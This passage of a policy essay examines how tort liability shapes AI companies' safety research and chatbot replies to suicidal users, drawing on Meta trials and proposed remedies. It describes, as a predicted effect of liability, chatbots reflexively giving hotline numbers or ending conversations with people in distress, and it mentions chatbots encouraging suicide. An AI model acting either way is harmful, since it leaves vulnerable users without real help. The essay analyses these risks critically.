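The closest comparison is social media. Meta hired social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affected users, according to *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026). In March 2026 the company lost two jury trials in which plaintiffs used its internal research. A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading users about safety, and a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her (Northeastern Global News).

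Companies seem to have become more guarded. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said that research teams once had relative freedom but apparently no longer do. TechDefused, a technology news site, reports that some companies have cut their safety research teams and restricted outside academics' access. In another Meta trial, in Tennessee, a senior data analyst told the jury that the company should not release its user research, because a well-known leak had shown him that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

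None of this measures how much research liability has prevented. Boland no longer works at the company, and firms may cut research teams to save money. Bad publicity may also have discouraged more research than the courts did. Worry about sensitive research was already growing after 2021, when Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, leaked internal findings about harm to users (The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*). Separating these causes would require counting the studies that companies ran and published before and after the lawsuits, and comparing them with similar companies that nobody sued.

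Liability's effect on products is easier to see. After the March verdicts, companies put more emphasis on children's safety, particularly age verification (Bloomberg Government, *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*, 2026). In August, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and to adopt new safeguards for young users (Gil, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). By October, Meta's recent penalties came to $42 billion (Olson, *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, 2026). Age verification is an existing technology, though, so the response to the verdicts shows companies adopting precautions but is little evidence of whether liability leads them to invent new ones.

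Lawsuits can also reveal research that companies have kept private. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, compared documents from the American cases with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok must publish in the European Union. It found a consistent gap between what the companies told the public about safety and what their internal data showed. The legal duty to report risks evidently did not make them disclose everything they knew.

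Outsiders can do some of the research if companies stop. The plaintiffs in New Mexico used work on Meta's safety features by Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. An academic could similarly hold long conversations with ChatGPT and grade the replies, but could not measure its activations. If the developer of a closed model decided not to study persona drift through the model's activations, nobody else could.

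Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that lawyers investigating private suits had directly helped to start car recalls. This supports the claim that negligence cases reveal dangers, but it doesn't show whether carmakers did more or less research as a result.

Toxic chemicals are the classic example of companies avoiding knowledge. In 1997 the law professors Margaret Berger and Wendy Wagner each explained why a manufacturer might rationally choose not to test its products. A person with cancer usually has to prove that the substance can cause the disease, and the manufacturer's own tests might prove it. Both professors argued from incentives and did not measure how often companies chose ignorance. Chatbot makers have less to gain from ignorance on this point, because the transcript already shows what the chatbot told the victim. Drug companies are a poor comparison,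 since regulators won't approve a new drug without tests.

### Whether liability makes chatbots worse at helping

Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, believe that liability could harm the people it is meant to protect. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, they argue roughly as follows:

1. Many people in distress get real help from chatbots, and would not go to a therapist or call a crisis line.
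2. Some of them will harm themselves whatever the chatbot says.
3. If the company may be liable for any conversation that preceded such harm, it will choose the reply that is easiest to defend in court.
4. That means giving a hotline number at the first mention of distress, or ending the conversation.
5. Such replies can make people feel ashamed or hopeless and stop them from confiding in anyone.

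They add that liability discourages companies from getting better at detecting suicide risk. They cite the precedent of social media, where major services heavily moderate or ban discussion of suicide, which pushes people towards places with less support.

The evidence for the first premise is encouraging but limited. Miers and Yeh cite a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, 13 percent of respondents aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92 percent of those found it helpful. Both findings are self-reported, and neither shows what would have happened without the chatbot. The third and fourth premises are predictions about companies.

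The best objection is to the third premise, because negligence law requires a family to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the death. A suicide after a conversation is not enough. The blunt reply also isn't always the safest one legally. If experts testify that cutting off a suicidal user is dangerous, a company that does so might be found careless. A company that used and tested instructions written with clinicians, like those in the study by Goel and colleagues, would have a strong defence.

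Miers and Yeh suggest considering a general shield against liability, but this would also protect companies that made no effort to improve safety. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts should perhaps set a high bar for claims that a chatbot gave a suicidal person dangerous information. But he thinks a company should still be accountable if it ignored strong signs of distress that readily available monitoring would have caught.

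This reply refutes the case for broad immunity, but part of the objection still holds. A family can sue over a transcript in which a chatbot encouraged a suicide. Suing is much harder when the person got a hotline number, closed the app, never asked for help again and later died, because nobody may ever connect the chatbot's response with the death. Companies therefore face more legal pressure over harmful encouragement than over unhelpful caution, even if both lead to deaths.

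The evidence from companies' behaviour so far is mixed. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations, the kind of retreat Miers and Yeh predict. OpenAI retrained its model with clinicians' help within two months of the Raines' suit. The lawsuits may not have caused either change, and neither company has shown what happened to users afterwards.

### Remedies and whom they reward

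A lawmaker who wants more safety research has to consider three kinds of company: labs that publish their methods, labs that keep them secret, and labs that copy what others publish. Present negligence law favors the copiers most, because they get a safer product and a record of care without paying for the research or creating the first evidence of a danger. The table gives only the likely effect of each remedy because nobody has tested any of them on AI companies.

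| Remedy | Lab that publishes | Lab that keeps quiet | Lab that copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for tested safeguards | Gains if its own method passes | Gains if its secret method passes | Gains most, with no research bill |
| Protection for published research | Gains most | Gains nothing | Gets more research to copy |
| Duty to test and disclose | Gains, because rivals must disclose too | Loses its secrecy or pays a penalty | Gets more to copy but must test its own model |
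| Insurance discounts | Gains if it uses the method | Gains if it shows the insurer its results | Gains the same discount more cheaply |
| Prizes and research grants | Gains most | Gains nothing | Gets more research to copy |

**Safe harbours** protect a company from some claims if its safeguards meet a set standard. California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have shielded developers who complied with standards written by third parties. According to Fathom, a policy group, experts might set such standards better than juries because courts decide what was reasonable only after someone has been hurt. By then the technology has changed so much that companies may learn little from the verdict about what to do next.

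A company could stop improving once it qualified for a safe harbour. AI Frontiers also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safer products. A better safe harbour would require an independent test of the chatbot's replies, expire after a year or so, and create only a presumption of reasonable care. A family could still win by showing that the company knew of a danger the test had missed.

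**Protection for safety research** could build on the federal rule that keeps safety measures taken after an injury from being used to prove fault. A legislature could stop plaintiffs from using a published study to prove its author was careless, but let them use it to show that a safer design was feasible. The company in the steering example would then risk less by publishing, and the family would keep evidence it needs for its design claim.

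The protection should cover only research that the company publishes promptly. If it also covered secret studies, Meta could have kept its internal research out of the March trials, and labs that didn't publish their findings would benefit most. Even under the narrower rule, a company might publish a finding about its chatbot just to keep families from using that finding to prove negligence.

**Duties to test and disclose** remove the advantage a company gains by not looking for harm. Ramakrishnan suggests that a company that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the harm, or if it never hired independent investigators. Kierans and colleagues argue that better documentation could make AI development both safer and cheaper, though this too is a prediction. Europe's experience with Meta and TikTok suggests that outsiders must be able to check companies'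 reports against internal data.

Ramakrishnan also suggests a penalty for failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer already uses. He would limit it to certain catastrophes, so it would not apply to a single suicide. If the penalty also covered ordinary injuries, it would push companies to copy one another's safeguards quickly. But it could also give them a reason to agree that none of them will be the first to adopt a new safeguard, as Osorio alleged the saw makers had done.

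**Insurance** could reward safety before anyone sues. Weil proposes making liability insurance mandatory for developers, with requirements that rise as models become more capable of causing harm (Berkman Klein Center). Developers could earn a discount by sharing test results confidentially with the insurer, so secretive labs would benefit as much as open ones. An insurer that covered several developers would have some reason to share a good safety method with all of them, since it would pay for all their accidents.

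The most useful combination for steering and monitoring would be a duty to test for drift, limited protection for companies that publish their results, and public money for methods that others can copy. The duty would stop companies from benefiting by not testing, and the protection would reduce the legal risk of being the first to report a problem. Grants matter because families and courts most need a trial of steering with people in real distress, which is expensive and whose results every competitor could use for free.
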